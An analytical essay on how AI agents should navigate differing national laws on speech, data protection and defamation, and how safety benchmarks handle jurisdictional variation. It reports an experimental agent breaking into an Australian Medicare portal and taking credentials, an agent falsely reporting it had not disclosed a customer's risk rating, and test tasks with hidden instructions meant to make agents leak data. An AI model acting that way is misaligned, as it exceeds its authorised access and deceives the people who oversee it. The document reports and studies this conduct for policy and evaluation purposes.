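The user's safety is a better reason to take local bans into account than the authority of the law, because even a ban with no moral force can put her in danger. An agent should know about the Thai law for the same reason a travel guide should, and it should warn her before it sends or publishes anything that could lead to a prosecution. Even a private message can be enough. In 2011 a Thai court sentenced Ampon Tangnoppakul to 20 years in prison over four text messages.

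Obeying a local law can endanger users when the law requires handing over information about them. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao emailed a foreign website, from a Yahoo account, a summary of official instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

An agent holds much more information about a user than an email company did, since it may store what the user asked, drafted and deleted, as well as what it inferred about them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China tell providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, and to keep safety logs for models that run on people's own devices. These logs could show what someone tried to ask.

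The argument for following the law does not require an agent to report its users. O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following agent as one that refuses to break the law on someone's behalf. Such an agent can refuse to write a blasphemous poem without telling the police who asked for it. If a law demands that the agent report the user, the premises about legitimacy would have to justify putting a person in prison, which is much harder than justifying a refusal to write a poem.

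### Comply narrowly, leave or defer

A provider that has doubts about a ban can still follow it narrowly. Its agent would withhold only what the law clearly forbids, do so only for users in that country, and tell them the law is the reason. Google did something like this in 2006, when it opened a censored search engine in China and put a notice on pages from which it had removed results, so users at least knew that something was missing.

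Telling users that content has been withheld matters more for an agent than for a search engine, because a missing search result leaves a gap, while an agent can write a smooth summary that hides the omission. If it summarises ten articles about Turkish politics but leaves out the two that criticise the president without telling the user, she will think she has the whole story. The agent should also never say anything false to comply with a ban, because withholding information is much easier to justify than deceiving the user.

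Narrow compliance isn't always possible. Under TC260's limits on refusals, a model would fail if it answered most questions about China's political system with "the law prevents me from discussing this." China's rules require an acceptable answer and don't count such a notice as one.

In such a case the provider can refuse to operate in the country. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and sent users to its Hong Kong site. China later blocked most of Google's services. Google no longer took part in the censorship, but Chinese users mostly turned to local search engines that followed the rules.

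If a provider leaves a country, users there also lose the agent's help with everything else. Few of a Ugandan user's requests concern homosexuality, and many may concern medicines, crops or school fees. Leaving therefore makes most sense when staying would require the provider to deceive its users or identify them to the police. It is a poor response to a ban that affects one request in ten thousand and that the agent can follow openly.

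The opposite view is that outsiders should defer to local judgement. On this view, an American company that ignores Uganda's law treats Ugandans as unable to govern themselves, as colonial powers did. The company would also suffer little of the harm if its product set off a riot in Kano, Nigeria, where crowds have attacked people over alleged insults to Islam. Local officials know far more about that danger than a safety team in California.

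This is a good argument for humility about facts, and it applies well to Germany, whose history gives it reasons to fear Nazi propaganda that Americans may not share. It is a weaker argument for obeying every ban. The people a ban silences are local too, and deferring to the government means siding with it against them. History also complicates the argument, because Uganda's original ban on gay sex came from British colonial law.

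### Three requests in Kampala

Suppose a gay man in Kampala asks a general-purpose agent what Uganda's 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act says about people like him. The agent should tell him, including which parts the Constitutional Court struck down. The Act bans promoting homosexuality, but explaining a statute isn't promotion on any sensible reading, and he needs the information to stay safe.

Then he asks where he can get an HIV test without anyone reporting him. The agent can help him find a clinic and tell him that the court struck down the Act's duty to report suspected offences. It should not save a note about why he asked. The note would be sensitive data under Ugandan law and could lead to his arrest if someone seized his phone.

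Finally he asks the agent to post his essay on why parliament should repeal the Act. The ban probably fails the human rights test, and it may prevent the debate that could change it. But he could face up to 20 years in prison if a court treated the essay as promotion, and he may not know that.

The agent should warn him of the legal risk before it does anything, and offer to help him write the essay without publishing it. If he understands the risk and still wants to publish, a provider with no staff in Uganda has little reason to stop him. A deployer with an office in Kampala might reasonably decline to post the essay, since its employees could face prosecution too. In that case the agent should tell him the law is the reason, and leave him free to post it himself.

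## Which country's rules apply to what an agent does

Uganda's ban on promoting homosexuality is the same for a provider with no staff there and a deployer with an office in Kampala, but Uganda can do far more to the deployer. It helps to separate three questions that people often run together:

- **Power:** Can a country's court or regulator take the case?
- **Governing law:** Which country's rules decide it? A court sometimes applies foreign law, for example because a contract says so.
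- **Enforcement:** Can anyone make the losing side pay or obey if its money and staff are elsewhere?

A regulator may decide that its rules apply to a foreign company but struggle to enforce them. Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition built on photographs it collected from the web. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million, concluding that the GDPR applied and that it had the power to impose the fine. Clearview disputes both points and says it has no office or customers in the EU. American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, so the authority said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

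### What ties an act to a country

Lawyers use the term "connecting point" for a fact that links an act to a country. A single act by an agent can have seven of them, each in a different place:

| Connecting point | A rule that relies on it |
|---|---|
| User | EU consumers can usually sue at home a business that directed its services at their country |
| Deployer | The GDPR covers companies established in the EU, wherever they process data |
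| Provider | The American rule on bulk data binds American companies |
| Server | South Africa's POPIA covers foreign companies that use equipment in the country |
| Recipient | The EU restricts sending personal data to recipients outside it |
| Data subject | Kenya's Act covers data about people located in Kenya |
| Place of harm | Australian courts hear defamation claims over articles that people read in Australia |

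Kolt and colleagues list most of these as options for deciding which law an AI system should follow, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Developers and users have limited choice. The insurer's contract can specify California law for disputes with its customer, but it doesn't bind the doctor she accuses, who never signed it, or a regulator in Nairobi.

### How far data protection laws reach

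Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to the processing of personal data "in the context of the activities" of a company's establishment in the EU. The person the data is about can be anywhere, so an insurer whose Berlin office handles a claim from a customer in Nairobi owes that customer GDPR duties.

The GDPR also covers companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services, even free ones, to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A website doesn't count as an offer just because Europeans can open it, but prices in euros or delivery to Germany would suggest one. An agent that tracked a Berlin politician's posts every week to build a profile would probably be monitoring him.

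Suppose a Canadian accountant with no business abroad uses an agent to sort her email, and one message names a woman in another country. The laws treat this differently:

| Law | When it covers a foreign company | Does it cover this email? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | It offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there | Probably not |
| China | It aims to provide products or services to people in China, or analyses or assesses their behaviour | Probably not |
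| South Africa | It uses means of processing in South Africa, other than just to forward data through the country | Only if it uses such means |
| Kenya | It processes data about people located in Kenya | Yes |
| Nigeria | It processes data about people in Nigeria | Yes |

Kenyan and Nigerian laws protect residents even from foreign companies with no local office, but no regulator could check every foreign inbox. In practice, what a company stands to lose in the country matters more than the wording of the law. Meta, which has a large business in Nigeria, settled with the country's data regulator in 2025 over a $32.8 million fine. That regulator would probably never contact the Canadian accountant.

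South Africa's test is harder to apply to agents because it depends on whether a customer's own phone counts as equipment that a foreign company "uses". If it does, the Act covers nearly every foreign app with South African customers. If it doesn't, a foreign provider could serve the whole country from servers abroad and stay outside the Act.

### Sending data abroad

Once one of these laws applies, it usually restricts sending personal data to other countries. The EU's data protection authorities say a transfer occurs when a company subject to the GDPR discloses personal data or makes it available to a separate organisation outside the EU. An insurer therefore makes a transfer when its agent passes a customer's details to a translation service outside the EU, but a customer who types her own details into a website there does not.

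Letting someone abroad view personal data can count as transferring it to their country. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. But in the Lindqvist case, about the Swedish parish web pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that putting data on a page hosted in the EU did not transfer it to every country where people could open the page.

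The GDPR allows transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Japan and South Korea. For other countries, a company can use standard contract clauses, but since a 2020 ruling it must also check that the destination's laws don't undermine the protection those clauses provide. Narrower exceptions apply, for example when the person explicitly consents after hearing about the risks, or when a contract with that person requires the transfer.

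China normally requires a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate before a company sends personal data abroad. A company that sends sensitive data about 10,000 or more people abroad in a year needs the security assessment. Since 2024 China has exempted transfers that are necessary for certain contracts with the person whose data is sent, such as hotel bookings. An agent in Shanghai could therefore send a guest's name to a hotel in Rome, but the exemption might not cover sending her dietary notes through a foreign translation tool first.

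South Africa and Nigeria allow transfers of personal data abroad if a law, contract or set of company rules gives the data adequate protection there. They also allow some transfers without that protection, including when the person consents or to perform a contract with the person. South Africa requires the regulator's prior approval to send sensitive data or children's data to a destination that lacks adequate protection.

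Section 49 of Kenya's Data Protection Act allows sensitive data to be processed outside Kenya only with the data subject's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards. Kenya counts the names of spouses and children as sensitive, so a foreign insurer would need that consent for an ordinary family policy.

### Where a statement does its harm

A web page has readers in many countries, so courts have had to decide where it harms someone's reputation. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), the Melbourne businessman Joseph Gutnick sued over an article in the online edition of the American magazine *Barron's*. The publisher, Dow Jones, argued that the case belonged in New Jersey, where its servers were. Australia's High Court held that the harm occurs where people download and read the article, so Gutnick could sue in Victoria under Victorian law.

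Dow Jones feared that publishers would have to check every article against the law of every country. The judges found this fear unrealistic, because a publisher who knows whom an article is about can usually tell which country's law matters. That reasoning works for a journalist writing about Gutnick, but less well for an agent that invents a crime and attaches it to a common name. The agent may not have any particular person in mind, let alone know where that person lives.

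EU law tries to limit how many courts can order a removal. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), an Estonian company sued in Estonia after a Swedish trade federation put it on a blacklist and accused it of "lies and deceit". The Court of Justice held that a company can seek removal and compensation for all its losses where its main interests lie, even if it is registered elsewhere. This company did most of its business in Sweden. It could not ask the courts of every country where people could read the blacklist to order its removal, because a single online statement cannot be corrected separately for each country.

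That ruling applies to defendants based in the EU. For other defendants, each member state mostly uses its own rules on jurisdiction. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a businessman living in Germany sue *The New York Times* there because the article had a clear connection to Germany. A person defamed by something written elsewhere can also choose German law if the harm occurred in Germany.

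### How far a removal order extends

A court that can order a post removed must also decide whether the order applies only in its own country. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to remove certain search results about people from every version of its search engine. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal only from the versions for EU countries, along with measures that seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the results on other versions. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

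A week and a half later, the same court ruled on a Facebook post that called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", among other things. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), it held that EU law doesn't stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove an illegal post worldwide, within the limits of international law. Such an order can also cover copies and posts with essentially the same message, provided Facebook doesn't have to assess each one independently.

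An Australian court was more cautious about ordering worldwide removal. After a teenager stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove 65 posts with video of the attack. X blocked the posts in Australia, but people there could still see them with a VPN, which hides a user's location, so the commissioner wanted X to hide them worldwide. Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order to do so, because the law required only reasonable steps and hiding the posts worldwide would let Australia decide what people in other countries could see. He also doubted that an American court would enforce such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

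The best argument for worldwide removal is that people can get around a local block. But if every country could remove whatever its own law forbids, Thailand could delete criticism of its king for readers in Kenya. Worldwide removal is easier to defend for a proven falsehood about a private person, which is false in every country, than for content that only some countries ban.

In 2019, India's Delhi High Court used another test, based on where the content was uploaded. It ordered Facebook, Google and Twitter to remove defamatory content worldwide if it was uploaded from India, but to block it only in India if it was uploaded from abroad. Facebook appealed. The test makes some sense for a person but less for an agent, whose posts may be sent from whichever data centre has spare capacity.

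### When the agent chooses its tools

An engineer usually decides in advance where an ordinary program will send data, but an agent can choose its tools and recipients while it works. Suppose a clinic in Berlin asks its agent to translate a discharge letter. The agent tries a German service, finds that it is down and switches to one in Singapore. The GDPR applies from the start, but its rules on transfers abroad become relevant only when the agent makes this switch, which no one at the clinic has approved.

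Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task under EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is practical for an agent with six fixed tools, but an agent with an open web browser can reach almost any site, so its provider could set limits in the inventory but not list every destination.

An AI agent's task can end up under another country's criminal law, as happened with an OpenAI agent in June 2026. Gibson reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) that OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI says its models were supposed to answer such questions from published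 statistics.

The agent had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

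According to OpenAI's later statement, the agent ran commands on the portal, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. In its first email to the Australian government, on September 10, the company had said there was no evidence of access to credentials either. OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies, including the Institute, where its agents had used outside browsing and download services.

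The connecting points were unusual:

- **User and deployer:** There was no outside customer, because OpenAI was running its own model.
- **Provider:** OpenAI is American.
- **Data subject:** There may not have been one, since the statistics were aggregate and OpenAI found no patient records among the files.
- **Tools:** Some belonged to other companies.
- **Place of harm:** The computer that the agent broke into belonged to an Australian government service.

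The task OpenAI set was linked to Australia mainly through the subject of the question. Looking up published figures would not have broken Australian law. The agent created the legally important link to Australia when it changed its target and method.

Australia's computer crime laws can apply to acts abroad whose results occur in Australia, so the country had good grounds to claim jurisdiction and apply its own law. Proving an offence is harder. In *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, which discusses similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore points out that prosecutors must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access. This is difficult if a model acted on its own or outside its parameters. The firm also expects that evidence will be hard to collect across borders.

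Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider whether Australia could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November, a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

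The government plans a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would then no longer have to find an employee who intended the break-in.

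Such an offence would not by itself help Australia collect a fine from a company in California. A company with a laboratory in Sydney has more to lose by ignoring an Australian regulator. The government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, recommends encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them.

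The review also recommends considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents within set deadlines. Australia could not have applied any law to the June breach without knowing about it. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but waited until September 10 to tell the government, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

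### One claim across four countries

In a cross-border version of the insurance example, the customer lives in Nairobi with her husband and children, and her employer is there too. On a trip to Berlin, she saw a doctor who slurred his words. The insurer's Los Angeles company handles her claim without help from its other offices, and its agent runs on a server in Seoul that a Korean company operates.

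She makes the same four requests, about her file, her medicine, her payout and her doctor. If the agent does everything she asks, at least these laws have a plausible claim:

| Law | What connects it | How strong is the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: data protection | The customer and her family | Strong |
| Kenya: investment advice | The customer receives the advice there | Strong if the insurer is paid for it |
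| Kenya: medical practice | The patient is there | Uncertain, as the law may not cover software |
| Kenya: defamation and cybercrime | The customer requests the post there | Moderate, as the doctor has little reputation there |
| Germany: defamation | The doctor's reputation | Strong |
| EU: GDPR | The doctor is in Berlin | Weak against the insurer, which offers him nothing and doesn't monitor him, but strong against a review site based in the EU |
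| EU: AI Act | People in Berlin read the post | Arguable, as the Act covers foreign deployers if the system's output is used in the EU |
| South Korea: data protection | The server | Strong against the company that runs it, uncertain against the insurer |
| South Korea: defamation | The post leaves from Seoul | Weak, but even a true statement could be a crime |
| United States and California: investment advice | The insurer advises from Los Angeles | Strong |
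| United States: financial privacy (GLBA) | The insurer is a financial institution | Plausible |
| California: medical practice | The insurer's location | Weak, as the patient is in Nairobi |
| California: defamation | The insurer's location | Strong as to the court's power, though the court may consider foreign law |

An agent that applied only the law of the user's location would miss the German, South Korean and American rules. If it used the server's location instead, it would look first to the law of South Korea, which has the least interest in the dispute.

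The doctor could probably sue the insurer in Berlin under German law, and he could enforce a judgment against any money it holds in Germany. If it held none there, he would need an American court to enforce the judgment. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The judgment must also be consistent with Section 230, the American law that protects online hosts. To enforce a German judgment against the customer, he would probably have to bring a new action in Kenya, because Kenya's statute on foreign judgments doesn't list Germany.

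Suppose the doctor sues the insurer in Los Angeles instead. The insurer has to preserve the agent's logs as evidence, but the customer asks it to delete her file. Kenya's Act lets a company restrict the use of data needed as evidence rather than erase it, so the two duties need not conflict.

The rules do conflict when the doctor's lawyers next ask for the pharmacy receipt. They want it because the medicine can cause confusion and the customer is the main witness to the doctor's slurred speech. If the judge finds the receipt relevant and no privilege protects it, the insurer must hand it over. But section 49 of Kenya's Act, read literally, forbids processing the customer's health data outside Kenya without her consent, which she refuses to give. Elsewhere the Act allows the use of sensitive data for legal claims, but section 49 doesn't repeat that exception.

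A foreign prohibition doesn't necessarily excuse the insurer in an American court. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts can order a party to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids it, although judges should weigh the foreign country's interests. The insurer would probably obey the judge, because the judge can punish it in the same lawsuit, while Kenya's regulator can fine it at most five million shillings (about $39,000). Before handing anything over, the insurer should tell the judge about section 49 and ask to disclose only the medicine's name and date, and only to the doctor's lawyers.

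## How AI risk lists and tests treat local differences

About a dozen laws could apply to the customer's four cross-border requests. Developers usually train and test AI systems using a list of risk categories, such as "privacy" or "defamation", rather than individual laws. This makes testing practical, but the list leaves out most of the differences between Kenyan and German law.

### How a law becomes a category

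One of the most detailed attempts to turn law into risk categories is now mainly of historical interest. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by a team from American universities and companies, drew on eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China, and on 16 policies from nine AI companies. The team worked in three steps:

1. They read every line and wrote down each risk that a document named.
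2. Where documents described similar risks in different words, they gave those risks one name.
3. They sorted the results into four levels, with 314 specific risks at the bottom, then 45 and 16 broader groups, and four at the top.

Grouping similar risks under one name removes most of the legal detail. OpenAI's policy at the time banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models banned the unlicensed practice of a profession. AIR 2024 puts both under "advice in heavily regulated industries", but they forbid different things. Telling a customer in Berlin to buy bonds because she will need her money soon would break OpenAI's rule if no professional had reviewed the advice, but it might not break Google's, because such advice usually needs no licence in Germany.

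According to AIR 2024, the EU, the United States and China share a category called "types of sensitive data". But China's list of sensitive personal data includes financial accounts and the EU's doesn't, so the category alone doesn't settle whether an agent should treat a bank statement as sensitive.

A list of risk categories may also not show which rules are binding. AIR 2024 finds 23 of its 45 mid-level groups in EU rules when it counts the AI Act's recitals, which are introductory passages that explain the law's aims but are not binding. Only seven appear in the Act's mandatory requirements.

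Tests also merge laws from different places. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) combined the GDPR, the American health privacy law HIPAA and Quebec's Law 25 into a single criterion, under which an agent leaks data if it passes on a detail that the task doesn't require. It applied this criterion to almost 5,000 runs and found leaks in 69% of the messages that agents sent each other and 27% of the final outputs, so checking only the final output would miss many leaks.

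But the three laws have different exceptions. HIPAA's rule about sharing only the minimum necessary information doesn't apply when a hospital sends a patient's record to another doctor for treatment. A test built on the merged criterion could count extra pages in that record as a leak, even though this part of HIPAA allows them.

### One verdict for every country

AIR 2024 has a category called "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Of the government and company documents it draws on, only those from China's government and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, include this category. The category overlaps with the first group of China's 31 risks.

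AIR 2024 calls this category specific to China, but it compared only three legal systems. Thailand's ban on insulting the king and South Korea's ban on praising North Korea also protect the state. The study included no African rules, so a developer would not learn from it about Kenya's protection of family details or Uganda's ban on "promoting" homosexuality.

The study is also unreliable on what its three legal systems have in common. It says they share seven categories but lists ten. The American part relies on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order was the only source for one category, harm to workers through surveillance or worse jobs.

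A current list is much shorter. AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories. Three of them are privacy, defamation and specialised advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that evaluator models mark each answer as "violating" or "non-violating". With one standard for everyone, the same answer gets the same mark wherever the user lives, although the law may treat it differently:

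| Category | An answer that gets one mark | How local law differs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Names a customer's children | Sensitive data in Kenya, ordinary personal data in Germany |
| Defamation | States truthfully, out of spite, that a doctor was drunk | Lawful in Los Angeles, possibly a crime in Seoul |
| Specialised advice | Tells a customer to buy bonds and avoid shares | Usually lawful in Berlin without a licence, probably needs registration in Los Angeles |

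AILuminate adapts to places mainly through language. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which describes version 1.1, lists English and French under "locale". AILuminate has since added Chinese. But people who share a language can live under different legal systems, as French speakers do in Paris, Montreal and Dakar, and Chinese speakers do in Shanghai and Singapore.

AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that AILuminate was designed for general-purpose systems in low-risk chat. MLCommons, which makes the test, doesn't present it as a test of legal compliance. Its president, Peter Mattson, called the French version "a first step" towards covering different cultures and value systems, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Version 1.1 covers only single exchanges, so it can't show whether an agent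 would email a pharmacy receipt to someone's employer.

Some tests make the loss of detail worse by giving full marks only to refusals. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, turned the 314 risks into 5,694 requests and gave a model zero for detailed help, even if it added a warning. Across the 22 models tested, advice in regulated industries was among the least refused categories, and Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused less than 20% of those requests.

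The researchers treated this as a safety gap, and some of it probably was. But an agent that refused every question about investing would score perfectly while withholding general explanations that are lawful in all four cities. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, partly because requirements differ between jurisdictions.

### Tests that change the language

The largest international test of agents in several languages took place in 2025. AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results.

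Two unnamed models worked as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so they sent no real emails and moved no real money. People fluent in each language marked every run as pass or fail.

The larger model, whose weights are private, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% by language. The smaller model, which anyone can download, averaged 23% and ranged from about 14% to 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the larger model, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

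In Kiswahili the larger model passed 51% of tasks, which is better than its average. The smaller one passed 20%, and it replied in Kiswahili only 74% of the time, often switching to English. The leakage tasks came in three kinds:

| Leakage task in Kiswahili | Number of tasks | Larger model passed | Smaller model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history | 29 | 21% | 0% |
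| The request is harmless, but a file or web page hides an instruction to leak data | 25 | 68% | 48% |
| The request is harmless, but a careless agent could leak something | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All leakage tasks | 79 | 52% | 24% |

In the last kind of task, an agent could fail without leaking anything, because it also failed if it refused or couldn't get a tool to work. Technical failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and the Kenyan team found that many leakage tasks failed because a file didn't exist. The figures therefore reflect competence as well as safety. Small differences between languages mean little, because each model did each task only once per language.

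The exercise also tested whether language models could replace the human markers by having two other models judge the same runs. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. On the Kiswahili leakage tasks, both disagreed with the humans about 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so they would be almost useless for checking whether an agent working in Kiswahili leaks information. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though in Mandarin they were stricter.

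People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. An agent that completes this task passes the test if such sharing is allowed and fails if it isn't.

The answer to this dispute depends on who the doctor is and why she needs the data. A doctor treating the patient has to know whose blood test she is reading, and both the GDPR and HIPAA normally let her receive it for that purpose. A doctor doing research may not need the name, and stricter conditions often apply to her. The Kenyan team saw the larger model miss this distinction when it shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who the recipient was or whether the patients had consented.

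Seah and colleagues recommend that testers agree in advance on the pass criteria for ambiguous tasks. That would make the marking more consistent, but if the testers agreed on one answer for all countries, it could still be wrong in some of them.

The exercise used the same pass criteria for all nine languages, including Kiswahili and Japanese, and none of the criteria covered what Kenyan or Japanese law required. Ten of the fraud tasks came from Kenya, but they dealt with phishing, impersonation and similar schemes, which are crimes almost everywhere. Another fraud task required the agent to invent a person and apply for an American social security number, and translating that task does not make it a test of Kenyan law.

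The 52% in the table is how often the larger model met a common standard when the task was in Kiswahili. It doesn't measure how often the model follows Kenya's data protection law. Many Kiswahili speakers live in Tanzania or Uganda, where Kenya's list of sensitive data doesn't apply.

### Tests that supply the rule

In a follow-up test, the Korean and Singaporean institutes told the agents much more about what they may share, to avoid arguments like the one about the doctor. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three unnamed models twelve office tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The tasks contained no hidden instructions meant to trick the agents. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every model on every task ten times.

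The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They asked, for example, whether an email contained an API key, a code that gives software access to an account. They avoided criteria such as "no sensitive information was disclosed" because a judge would have to decide what was sensitive.

The table shows how often a run met every criterion, both for completing the task and for protecting data. Singapore and South Korea each designed six of the tasks, and both institutes tested all twelve:

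| Tasks and testers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, tested by Singapore | 17% | 58% | 23% |
| Singapore's tasks, tested by South Korea | 15% | 35% | 27% |
| South Korea's tasks, tested by Singapore | 21% | 36% | 19% |
| South Korea's tasks, tested by South Korea | 20% | 32% | 18% |

These scores make the agents' behaviour look worse than it was. The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, so most bad runs broke only one or two. But a single breach can be serious, such as sending a password to the wrong person. Model B scored 58% and 35% on the same tasks, which shows how much the result depends on who builds the test.

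As in AgentCIScope, agents that did the job well were not always safe. In one Singaporean task, a customer whose laptop delivery was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the models handled the delivery question perfectly every time, but none of their runs met all the safety criteria.

One of the South Korean tasks comes close to testing contextual integrity, because what the agent may share depends on who receives it. The agent passes a customer's request to two outside partners. It may tell the delivery company her name and address but not whether she has paid, while the other partner may receive her contract and payment status but not her name or address.

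The agent must first read a company guideline that sets these limits. One of them bars the agent from giving the first partner the customer's resident registration number, which South Korean law also restricts. The test therefore shows whether an agent follows a rule it has been given, but not whether it would have known the law without the guideline.

A company's rule can also conflict with the law. In the refund task, the customer's file contained a "critical" risk rating and notes about her past refunds, which company policy barred the agent from sharing with her. In one run the agent recognised the policy, told her about the rating anyway, and then reported that it had not. Baek and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure, and the false report may be worse than the disclosure.

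But the customer's risk rating is also her personal data, and the GDPR gives people a right to see their data, with some exceptions. If she lived in Berlin and formally requested her data, an agent that kept following the policy could pass this test while causing the company to break the law.

### What models know about other countries

If nobody gives the agent a rule, it has to rely on what its model has learned about the country. *SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such knowledge for both law and custom. It has 2,342 questions based on rules from 50 countries. One example concerns giving a man a green hat, which is harmless in many places but offensive in China, where it suggests that his partner is unfaithful.

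Even GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, mentioned only 38% of the rules that its answers should have covered. With the correct rules in the prompt, it still mentioned only 51%. A smaller model trained on similar questions reached 52% without that help. Some of the failure therefore came from not using rules it had been given, which looking up more statutes would not fix. These models are now far out of date, but the difference between not knowing a rule and not using it still matters for testing newer ones.

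The reference rules are a weaker part of SafeWorld. GPT-4-turbo drafted 100 rules for each country, language models checked them against web sources and their own knowledge, and local people hired through an online marketplace made the final check. GPT-4-turbo also extended the list to regions and ethnic groups. This is a cheap way to cover 50 countries, but a model can't draft a rule it has never learned, so the test will tend to miss the obscure laws that agents are most likely to break. Local people can also recognise a custom more easily than they can check a statute.

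The paper itself gets a local difference wrong when it says that India's national law prohibits cow slaughter but that some states, such as West Bengal, allow it. India has no national ban, because its constitution leaves the matter to the states, so West Bengal's law is not an exception to a national rule.

SafeWorld also calls for models to refuse some questions that compare legal systems. Refusing makes sense when a user asks which nation is more civilised, but a company choosing where to store medical records needs to know whether German or Kenyan law is stricter.

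A more recent study has much better reference data, though it covers customs rather than law. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in each of ten situations, for a total of 150 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings.

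All four models underestimated how much societies differ, predicting differences that were on average less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their predictions and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

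When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its US predictions. An agent that has no information about where its user lives may therefore default to something like American norms. But the ratings were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey, so this default may not fit even American users well.

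The survey participants were mostly university students, so the results may not describe whole populations. To check whether this explained the errors, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict students' answers specifically, but its predictions barely improved. The study also did not directly examine law, and a model could know Kenya's statutes well while misjudging Kenyan manners. The findings matter most for questions that statutes leave open, such as what people expect an employer to know about a worker's health.

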